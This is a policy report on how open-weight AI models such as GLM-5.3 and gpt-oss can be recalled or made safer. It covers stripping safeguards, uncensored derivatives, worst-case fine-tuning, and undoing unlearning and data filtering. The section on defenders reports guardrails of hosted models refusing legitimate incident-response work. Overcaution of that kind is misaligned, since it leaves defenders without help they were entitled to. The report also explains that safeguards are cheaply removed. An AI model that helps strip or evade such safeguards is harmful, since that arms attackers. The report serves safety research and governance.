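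| Full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 0 | 4 | 6 (Claude Mythos Preview) |

ExploitBench tests models on known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, which GLM-5.3 built in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a gap that could easily be chance. Z.AI's card lists a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, but this isn't comparable to the 12% because it includes credit for partial progress and combines the best results from several runs.

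Anthropic interprets the third test as showing that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold that GLM-5.2 had not. This is weak evidence, because GLM-5.3 succeeded only four times and GLM-5.2 never did. If the two models were equally good and had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about one time in 16. Z.AI's larger test makes a real improvement much more likely, since the number of solved tasks more than tripled.

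One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is a single case, but it is closer to a real attack than the benchmarks because nobody had told the model where the bugs were.

Anthropic sells competing models, so it had a commercial interest in showing that an open one was unsafe. But other testers also found strong cyber abilities. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. In October the security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an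 openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Z.AI's account of where these abilities came from is a little misleading. In its model card, the company calls them "emergent" and says they developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. The company must therefore have expected some improvement, though the size of it may have been a surprise.

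GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. So even if a withdrawal removed every copy of GLM-5.3, a well-funded group could start from a copy of GLM-5.2 and try to repeat the training.

### Copies without safeguards

Anthropic's study also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Some of this difference may be due to hosting, because Anthropic can add filters on its own servers, while developers of downloadable models can't keep such filters in place once others run the model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in another set of tests after the researchers removed its safeguards.

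Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. That is more than the $200 the NTIA cited in 2024 for a small Llama 2 model, but a criminal group could easily afford it. Only one person has to pay it, because everyone else can download the altered model.

The French news site Le Fil IA (2026), summarising an article in The Decoder, reported on 30 September that versions without safeguards were already circulating online. That was 33 days after the release, but the first may have appeared much earlier.

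Ordinary derivatives spread faster. By 6 September, nine days after the release, the model's Hugging Face page listed 37 quantizations, three fine-tunes and 410,074 downloads. Most of these downloads are very unlikely to represent people storing the full model, which takes up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Still, if Z.AI had found a fault that week, it would have had to contact the makers of 40 declared derivatives.

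GLM-5.3's size keeps some people from using it. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, with the model compressed to about 2.3 bits per weight, while a compressed Gemma 4 31B needs only 20 gigabytes. A gaming computer can't run GLM-5.3, so its owner would have to rent a server or find a company that hosts an altered copy. Hosting companies are therefore a better point of control for this model than for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which runs on home computers.

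The barrier is lower for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights. Z.AI first offered it anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, then confirmed what it was and released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. The larger model has a different licence. Le Fil IA reports that in Anthropic's tests, Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.AI's access prices.

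### One removal in October

In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that similar models were still on the site. The same uploader offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, which people could download after accepting conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account said its GLM-5.3 derivative was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

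Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An uploader can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for attacks, so many of the altered models on the site may be within the rules. Based on their tags, there were more than 6,500 altered models in July. The decision to remove one version was easy because its purpose was in its name.

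But the derivative described as built for offensive cybersecurity also seems to break this rule, so the policy doesn't explain why it stayed up. More likely, Hugging Face acts on particular complaints and doesn't search for such models systematically, as with Civitai's re-uploads.

Even if Hugging Face enforced the rule consistently, an uploader whose model was deleted could put it back with a milder description. The same weights would clearly break the rule if uploaded as an attack tool, but not if uploaded as an "unrestricted" assistant. Enforcement may still do some good, since a criminal with little skill is less likely to find a model that nobody advertises for crime.

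The people Stokel-Walker interviewed disagree about whether the platform should host such models. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called them "certainly problematic" and warned that anyone could now get a model nearly as capable as the best ones, without guardrails. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the finished models to everyone.

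Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls them censorship. He thinks removing them just turns a model into "an answering machine", which people may want for harmless reasons. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how such removal works, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

Woodward's argument is the strongest for GLM-5.3. Weidmann is right that the altered model has many harmless uses, but most of them don't need this particular model. A novelist tired of refusals, for example, can use a weaker one. The people who gain most from using an altered GLM-5.3 instead of an altered small chatbot want its special strength, attacking software, and some of them are criminals.

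Hugging Face could refuse to host copies with safeguards removed, whatever the uploader calls them, if the base model can build exploits, and remain more tolerant of altered small models. This would be more workable than judging models by their behaviour instead of their descriptions, as AI Forensics did with undressing tools. A test of whether a model helps with attacks would also flag Z.AI's own upload, because simple techniques defeat its safeguards most of the time.

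Lineage records would help enforce such a rule. People who publish altered models have little reason to hide the parent model, and comparing weights could find many of the copies whose parent is hidden. Declared lineage does little to get a fix to people who want the hazard, but it can help a platform find the files they share.

### Mirrors without a host

A platform can delete only the copies it stores. In 2026, the projects Pirate Face and LibreAGI built peer-to-peer mirrors so that models would outlast the sites hosting them. As with the LLaMA torrent of 2023, a file stays available as long as the participants online together have all its pieces, even if Hugging Face deletes its copy.

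These mirrors weaken withdrawal most for popular models, since a mirror works only while somebody keeps the files and stays online. A full copy of GLM-5.3 fills a large disk, and people may stop storing it when better models appear. Mirrors of small adapters, which take little space, could last much longer.

They may also make it harder for a fix to reach people who want one. Peer-to-peer networks usually identify a file by a hash of its contents, so a corrected model gets a separate entry and the old one stays unchanged. Someone who downloads a backdoored model from a mirror may see no link to the repaired version. If someone recorded the hash while the official copy was online, people can use it to check that a mirror's file is genuine. WizardLM-2's users could not easily do this.

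A platform that deletes a model for safety reasons should assume that people who want the model will find another copy, and should judge the deletion by how many casual users it keeps away.

### Defenders who need a model that answers

Hugging Face has its own reason to value open models with looser safeguards. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its network and taken tens of thousands of actions. Axios reported that the breach involved OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) described it as one of the first documented attacks of this kind outside a laboratory.

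Analysts who use an AI model to investigate a break-in have to give it large amounts of real attack data, which can look much like a request for help with an attack. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, published on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) says the company's team first tried leading models through companies' paid services. This didn't work because the American models' guardrails interfered, so the team used GLM-5.2 instead. Boudier advises other security teams to have an open model running on their own machines before they are attacked.

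This is good evidence that strict safeguards can hurt defenders during an attack. A company responding to a break-in may not have time to apply for a special access programme, and may not want to send its internal records to another company. Z.AI made a similar case for GLM-5.3, which it called an "open shield". It argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong defensive tools.

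The incident is weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3 or hosting altered copies of it. The team managed with GLM-5.2, which solved fewer than a third as many tasks as GLM-5.3 on Z.AI's exploit test, and analysing an attack doesn't require a model that can build one. Defenders who search their own software for flaws benefit from the stronger model, but many could have used it through Z.AI's partner programme if the company had expanded the programme instead of ending the restrictions after two weeks. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, though that doesn't make its account of the refusals less credible.

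A dangerous model is harder to replace when defenders use it too. Suppose Z.AI asked everyone to delete GLM-5.3 and switch to a GLM-5.4 that refused far more requests about security. Criminals would keep the old version, and so would many security teams, for the same reason that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. Z.AI therefore couldn't treat everyone who ignored the request as suspicious. It might get more defenders to switch by offering a version that helps with investigations but no longer writes complete exploits, if it could separate the two abilities.

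### When a published model turns out to be too dangerous

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), joint guidance for developers of the most capable open-weight models. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model with open weights because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people remove its safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, with precautions by both the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer suspends or postpones the release of a red model.

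Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release but don't assign it a zone. They list full release of the weights only under green, and staged release under yellow. A staged release like Z.AI's ends with the weights in public, so someone must eventually decide that the model is safe enough even without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues don't specify what evidence would justify that decision, or how long the stages should last. They do advise developers to test before release what a skilled attacker could get out of an altered model, and by that standard Anthropic's results a month later are worrying.

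They also say that if developers publish a model and later judge it to be red, mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses", because nobody can reverse the release. Elsewhere they describe tools that could form part of such a response. Platforms can check who downloads a model and monitor its use, investigators can trace derivatives, and organisations can share warnings about incidents.

But they don't turn these tools into a procedure. They don't assign anyone to decide when a published model has become red, set a deadline for telling platforms and hosting companies, or require the developer to take down its own copy. They also treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone alters a released model for harmful purposes.

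If CAISI's September assessment had led Z.AI to put GLM-5.3 in the red zone, Hugging Face could not have determined from the framework whether to delete Z.AI's page, the 37 quantizations or only the copies without safeguards. A company using the model to defend its network also would not have known whether it was supposed to stop.

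## gpt-oss: testing and removing hazards before release

A developer who can't recall a model has a strong reason to look for its worst hazards before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. The model has 117 billion weights, runs on a single data-centre chip and carries the same Apache 2.0 licence as WizardLM-2.

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July. On 11 July the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests and wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, added, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late.

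According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company could not add safeguards or revoke access if determined attackers retrained gpt-oss after release. OpenAI therefore also tested versions that a capable attacker might make.

### Worst-case versions for biology and hacking

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe these tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

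The group first trained gpt-oss-120b further until it almost never refused harmful requests, and found that this could be done without reducing its general abilities. The group then made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It trained the biology version to search the web more effectively and to answer specialist questions, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI released neither version.

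| Test | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about making biological threats | 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below the experts |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below the experts |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts |
| Professional hacking challenges | No expert score | About 3 points below OpenAI's closed model o3 |
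| Attacks on five practice networks | No expert score | 0% without hints |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding web search. The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version beat the experts. The model therefore already had an ability that its refusals kept out of the test results, and attackers can remove refusals cheaply.

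The hacking version barely improved on the original. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and training on more hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

### How OpenAI decided to release it

OpenAI's decision on whether to release gpt-oss depended on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

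On the first question, OpenAI mainly used o3, which it had placed below High, for comparison. The biology version scored lower than o3 on every in-house biology test except the one on practical knowledge, where it led by a point. In the model card's results, which used the release version of gpt-oss, o3 leads on that test too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither worst-case version reached High.

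For the second question, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. In SecureBio's tests, the worst-case version of gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. Two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. On most tests, at least one open model then scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models worst-case training, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which supports OpenAI's answer.

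The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because two models with equal scores can pose different risks, and OpenAI can monitor and correct only o3. OpenAI's closed models were also close to its High threshold for biology. In July it had started to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area.

Outsiders can't fully check the decision either. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 working days, and adopted nine of METR's 17. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Readers can therefore see gpt-oss's scores but don't know which scores would have stopped the release.

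METR also points out that OpenAI assumed an attacker with limited resources in its tests. The tests did not cover a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publishes the result for others to develop further. OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case tests for its own later fine-tunes, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which sort content according to a written policy. Its reason was that it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That is sensible for those fine-tunes, but it would not apply to the start-up's model, which would be trained on biology data.

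### Open models a year later

In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the five practice networks unaided. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 succeeded in some of Irregular's simulated attacks, which shows that open models can now carry out a whole attack, although the two sets of exercises differ. General reasoning also improved quickly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known benchmarks.

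The weights of gpt-oss-120b have not changed since its release, but attackers now have better tools for retraining it. Wallace and colleagues listed their small supply of specialist training data among the limits of their tests, and newer models can help write more of this data. Their 2025 result is therefore an estimate of what a skilled attacker could do that year. OpenAI could repeat the tests every year, but a worse result would come too late to stop the release.

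Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A developer who publishes weights therefore needs a safety margin from the start.

### Unlearning, and how quickly it comes undone

A developer who finds a hazard before release can try to remove it instead of cancelling the release. One way is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge and costs far less than training a new model. Circuit breaking, one unlearning method, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text and leaves its processing of other text mostly unchanged.

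Further training can quickly undo the removal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of tests in which researchers reversed the effects of existing methods within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly after processing a batch of examples.) The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* puts the effort at dozens of examples and a matter of minutes. This is likely because training a finished model mostly teaches it new behaviour that hides the old knowledge, and a little more training makes that knowledge accessible again.

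Even harmless training can undo the protection, which quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on patient records might restore the dangerous knowledge without meaning to or noticing. So unlearning is a poor fix even for holders of the weights who want it to last.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

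O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model in the first place by filtering its training text. They used harmless biology questions related to weapons as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. More than 91% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the fuller version of the filter, a small language model then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

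The second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped that stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training.

The group then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. This format matters because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions.

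The filtered models resisted further training on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Training on encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered-out knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and someone who can run that many steps can run more. Good training material may be the greater obstacle. The documents they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and really dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But only one person has to do the work and publish the result, as with the removal of GLM-5.3's safeguards.

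Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupted the models' use of the supplied text as well as their recall of the information, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

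The group adds that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. That limits the damage, though a novice may still need the model to explain it. Filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

### Halving the biology data in gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. After the same training to stop them from refusing requests, the two models did about equally well in biology.

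OpenAI and *Deep Ignorance* tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. OpenAI's comparison concerned halving some datasets, and a model can learn a fact from the half that remains, especially if many documents repeat it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the topic and compared models that were otherwise alike, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in more than their biology data. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, suggest that success may depend on the details of the filtering. They add that developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question for gpt-oss.

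Researchers extended the work in 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated it on a larger language model.

- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests models of up to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and did no damage elsewhere. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging.

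- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering. While training a model on filtered text, they also repeatedly pushed its weights away from the unwanted knowledge, for which they used medicine as a stand-in. With 1 billion weights, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one as a model protected by filtering alone.

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concerns removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This could spare much of the harmless text that a word list throws away.

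In their November framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences, but advise developers not to rely on it alone. The evidence for biology seems to support that view. It is much less clear that filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. GLM-5.3 also gained its hacking skill by practising after its main training, and filtering the earlier training text would not have prevented that practice. Filtering also seems to work poorly for habits such as writing insults, which a model can pick up without specialised facts.

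### Why a cleaned second version comes too late

Suppose OpenAI had found a year after the release that gpt-oss-120b could help a novice make a biological weapon. It could publish a cleaned version, but someone who wanted that help would choose whichever source cost least:

$$\text{cost of the ability} = \min(\text{old copy},\ \text{undoing the removal},\ \text{another model})$$

If undoing the removal cost $200,000 but the old version was free on a mirror, the ability would cost nothing. Making the removal ten times harder to undo would not change this. The strength of the removal would matter only if the old copies somehow disappeared, and a few minutes of further training might then be enough to restore the ability in a version cleaned by unlearning.

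Filtering is stronger, but applying it to a finished model requires training again from the beginning. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A filter like O'Brien and colleagues' would add roughly 1% to the computing cost if used before the first training run. Filtering early doesn't always spare developers from retraining, because they may discover that the filter missed too much only when they test the finished model.

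Retraining a model from scratch is harder to undo than unlearning, but it does less for existing derivatives. Makers of fine-tunes can add an unlearning correction to their own models. To benefit from retraining, they would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new model.

A cleaned version can still help if people who have no interest in the hazard switch to it. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers stop downloads of a harmful model and offer a safer replacement, which may make the old one obsolete sooner. Users may stay with the old model, as many did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, unless the replacement is clearly better at ordinary work.

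### Small additions over many releases

The marginal-risk argument is based on the last term in the formula, another model. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If Kimi K2 already gives the same help with biology, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody, and researchers and companies lose a useful model. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could not intervene after publication.

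The argument is sound for a single release if the older model is an equal substitute, but test scores don't fully establish that. Wallace and colleagues concede that one model may be easier to run or retrain than another with the same score, and gpt-oss-120b was designed to fit on one chip.

Comparing each new model only with the best existing open model works badly as a rule for a whole industry. Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, that serious danger begins at 60, and that developers may publish anything up to three points above the best existing model. Seven releases, each three points above the last, would take open models to 61. Developers might not notice the individual increases, because some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide. Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern and say that developers should also consider absolute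 risk.

This problem is worse because developers can't recall released models. If they could, removing a dangerous model would lower the baseline for judging the next one. Because copies survive, the baseline only rises, and developers can cite one careless release indefinitely to justify others like it. The baseline rose within weeks during OpenAI's tests, when Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and made gpt-oss look less exceptional by comparison.

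One developer's restraint often achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model the next month, which is an argument for the marginal test. But the competitor can make the same argument, and then no developer ever has a reason to stop. OpenAI avoided this problem in principle by also requiring the worst-case model to stay below High, whatever other companies had published. That limit would restrain a series of releases only if OpenAI kept it fixed, and outsiders can't check whether it does while the thresholds are secret.

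Developers could also measure every release in a given year against the open models available on 1 January. In the example, the second release would score 46, six points above the starting level, and break the three-point limit. The drawback is that a developer would sometimes have to withhold a model even though a competitor had already made the same abilities public.

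## European recall powers and the record of product recalls

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to recall an AI model. The power comes from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company supplying AI in the Union, wherever the company is based. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

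The Commission does not appear to have asked for a recall by early December 2026, and has mainly asked questions so far. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

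A recall would normally come at the end of a long process. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers of the AI Office, which can demand information, then evaluate the model, then request measures. The Office prefers to start with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This process suits a hosted model because the company can still change it when the talks end. But people downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 400,000 times in its first nine days, so talks that begin after an open-weight release are likely to finish after many people already have copies.

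### Recalling a "system" and recalling a "model"

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a recall under the AI Act as any measure that aims to get an AI system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a developer who asked every known holder to delete their copies would have carried out a recall in this sense even if only 5% did so.

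A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The term covers a hospital but not a man who makes fake nudes of a neighbour at home. The definition of a recall therefore leaves out many of the people most likely to keep a harmful model.

Both definitions also concern AI systems, which are working products such as chatbots, and a model is only one component of a system. Yet *Article 93* of the Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged. Because the Act doesn't define the recall of a model, the Commission would presumably apply these definitions to models by analogy.

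The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a provider's promises binding. This may be the more useful power for open weights, because a developer could promise before release to publish the model in stages or to keep a list of recipients.

The Act also requires some providers to act without waiting for a request. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, such as software that decides on loans. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duty to December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for the others.

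Once Article 20 applies, it will help with faults that holders want fixed. A bank that supplies a loan system built on Gemma will have a legal reason to follow news about Gemma's faults. The bank may not hear about them from Google, because the article requires the system's provider to send warnings, not the developer of the model inside it.

### Who would have to act

Suppose the AI Office finds a backdoor in Gemma 4 31B and the Commission asks Google to recall the model. Google is the provider because it developed the model and published it under its own name.

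Google would need to know which files the request covered. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after its main training begins, so Gemma 4 31B is one model before and after the repair of July 2026. A request that gave only the model's name could cover repaired files as well as faulty ones, so the Commission would do better to list the revisions and their hashes.

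To withdraw the model, Google could delete the files from its own pages or block downloads from the EU, since the Commission's power concerns the EU market. For a recall, it could also contact redistributors and hosting companies, publish the hashes and offer a corrected version. It could not disable the copies on other people's disks. The Commission may request only what is "necessary and appropriate", so Google would have a good argument that these steps were enough to comply. No court has yet decided how much effort is enough.

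Hugging Face would not receive the request because, according to the guidelines, the provider of a model uploaded to somebody else's repository is the developer that uploaded it, not the repository's owner. Hugging Face would not count as a distributor either, because the Act defines distributors as suppliers of AI systems, not models. The Commission could still ask Hugging Face for help, and the platform could remove copies under its own rules. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services to deal with notices of illegal content, but it is unclear whether a copy of a recalled model would qualify.

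Accounts that re-upload other people's models probably fall outside Article 93 too. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market, which means supplying it there for the first time. The people who put WizardLM-2 back on Hugging Face didn't develop the model or have it developed, and they weren't the first to supply it.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, large-scale danger from the most advanced models). Their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

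For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the training compute would be about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at the price of $2 an hour assumed earlier. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards might cost $1,200, which would buy about 600 chip-hours at the same price. Under this test, almost nobody who publishes a model with its safeguards removed becomes its provider, and the Commission concedes that few modifications of any kind currently meet the test.

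The test is only indicative, though. Under the general rule, the Commission could reasonably argue that removing the safeguards of a model that can build exploits significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing the removal took. That reading would let the Commission send a recall request to whoever made the altered copy, if it could identify them.

The guidelines also affect how developers license their models. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. EU law therefore gives developers a reason to choose licences that permit redistribution, such as Apache 2.0, which allowed people to keep sharing WizardLM-2. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

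A developer can prepare for a recall without giving up the exemption. The guidelines allow the developer to verify users before they download a model, and to process their personal data strictly for the model's security. A list of recipients kept only to warn them of faults would probably meet that condition.

### The new ban on undressing tools

The EU has a stronger rule for sexual images that doesn't depend on Article 93. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Nobody may supply a system intended for this. The ban also covers a system for which such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical modification, if it lacks reasonable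 safeguards.

This seems to fit many of the undressing tools that AI Forensics found in Hugging Face's Spaces, because a Space is a working system and few of the Spaces it examined checked their output. An adapter that depicts a real person is harder to classify because it does nothing until a user loads it into other software.

The ban is weaker against copies that people already have. Providers must correct misuse when they learn of it, but the Digital Omnibus requires only measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Its ban on using such a system applies to deployers, so someone acting for purely personal reasons is probably not covered, though ordinary criminal law may still apply.

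### How many products come back

Carmakers have most of what a developer of open-weight models would need for a recall. Every car has a unique identification number. American states record the owner's name and address, and carmakers use those records to write to owners. The repair is free, and the owner is often the person endangered by the defect.

Many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that carmakers had repaired an average of about 65% of the vehicles in recalls from 2000 to 2008. In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, put the average at about 75%. Owners of older cars respond less often. Many of these cars have changed hands several times, and their owners seldom visit a dealer. Developers face a similar problem when they try to trace a model through a chain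 of derivatives.

The results are much worse for ordinary consumer goods. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65% of all recalled items, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The 65% includes stock still with manufacturers and shops, so most of the corrections were withdrawals rather than recalls, in the terms used here.

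The 6% figure probably understates how effective consumer recalls are. Someone who throws away a recalled $15 toy rarely tells the manufacturer, so the toy counts as uncorrected although it is no longer dangerous. Deleted copies of a model would be miscounted in the same way, since people don't report deleting a file. The comparison is still discouraging for developers, because the developer of an open-weight model, like the maker of a toaster, usually has no list of the people who have it.

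The largest car recall in United States history involved airbags made by the Japanese company Takata. Their propellant could deteriorate in heat and humidity, so that an airbag might explode in a crash and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. The explosions have killed more than two dozen people in the United States, and carmakers there recalled about 67 million of the airbags.

Carmakers had replaced well over 80% of the recalled airbags by the mid-2020s, after about a decade of work, but millions were still on the road. NHTSA had them start with the cars whose airbags were most likely to kill someone, which were older models in hot, humid states. An independent monitor followed their progress. When owners didn't respond to letters, carmakers called, texted or visited them at home, and some sent mechanics to do the repair there.

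Samsung did better with the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose battery could catch fire. By December 2016, about three months after the first recall, it had recovered more than 93% of the phones in the United States. Owners could get a refund or a different phone, and airlines had banned the Note 7 from their planes. Samsung then announced an update that would stop the remaining phones from charging.

Developers of open-weight models could copy some of these methods.

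| What helped | Example from products | Nearest equivalent for open weights |
|---|---|---|
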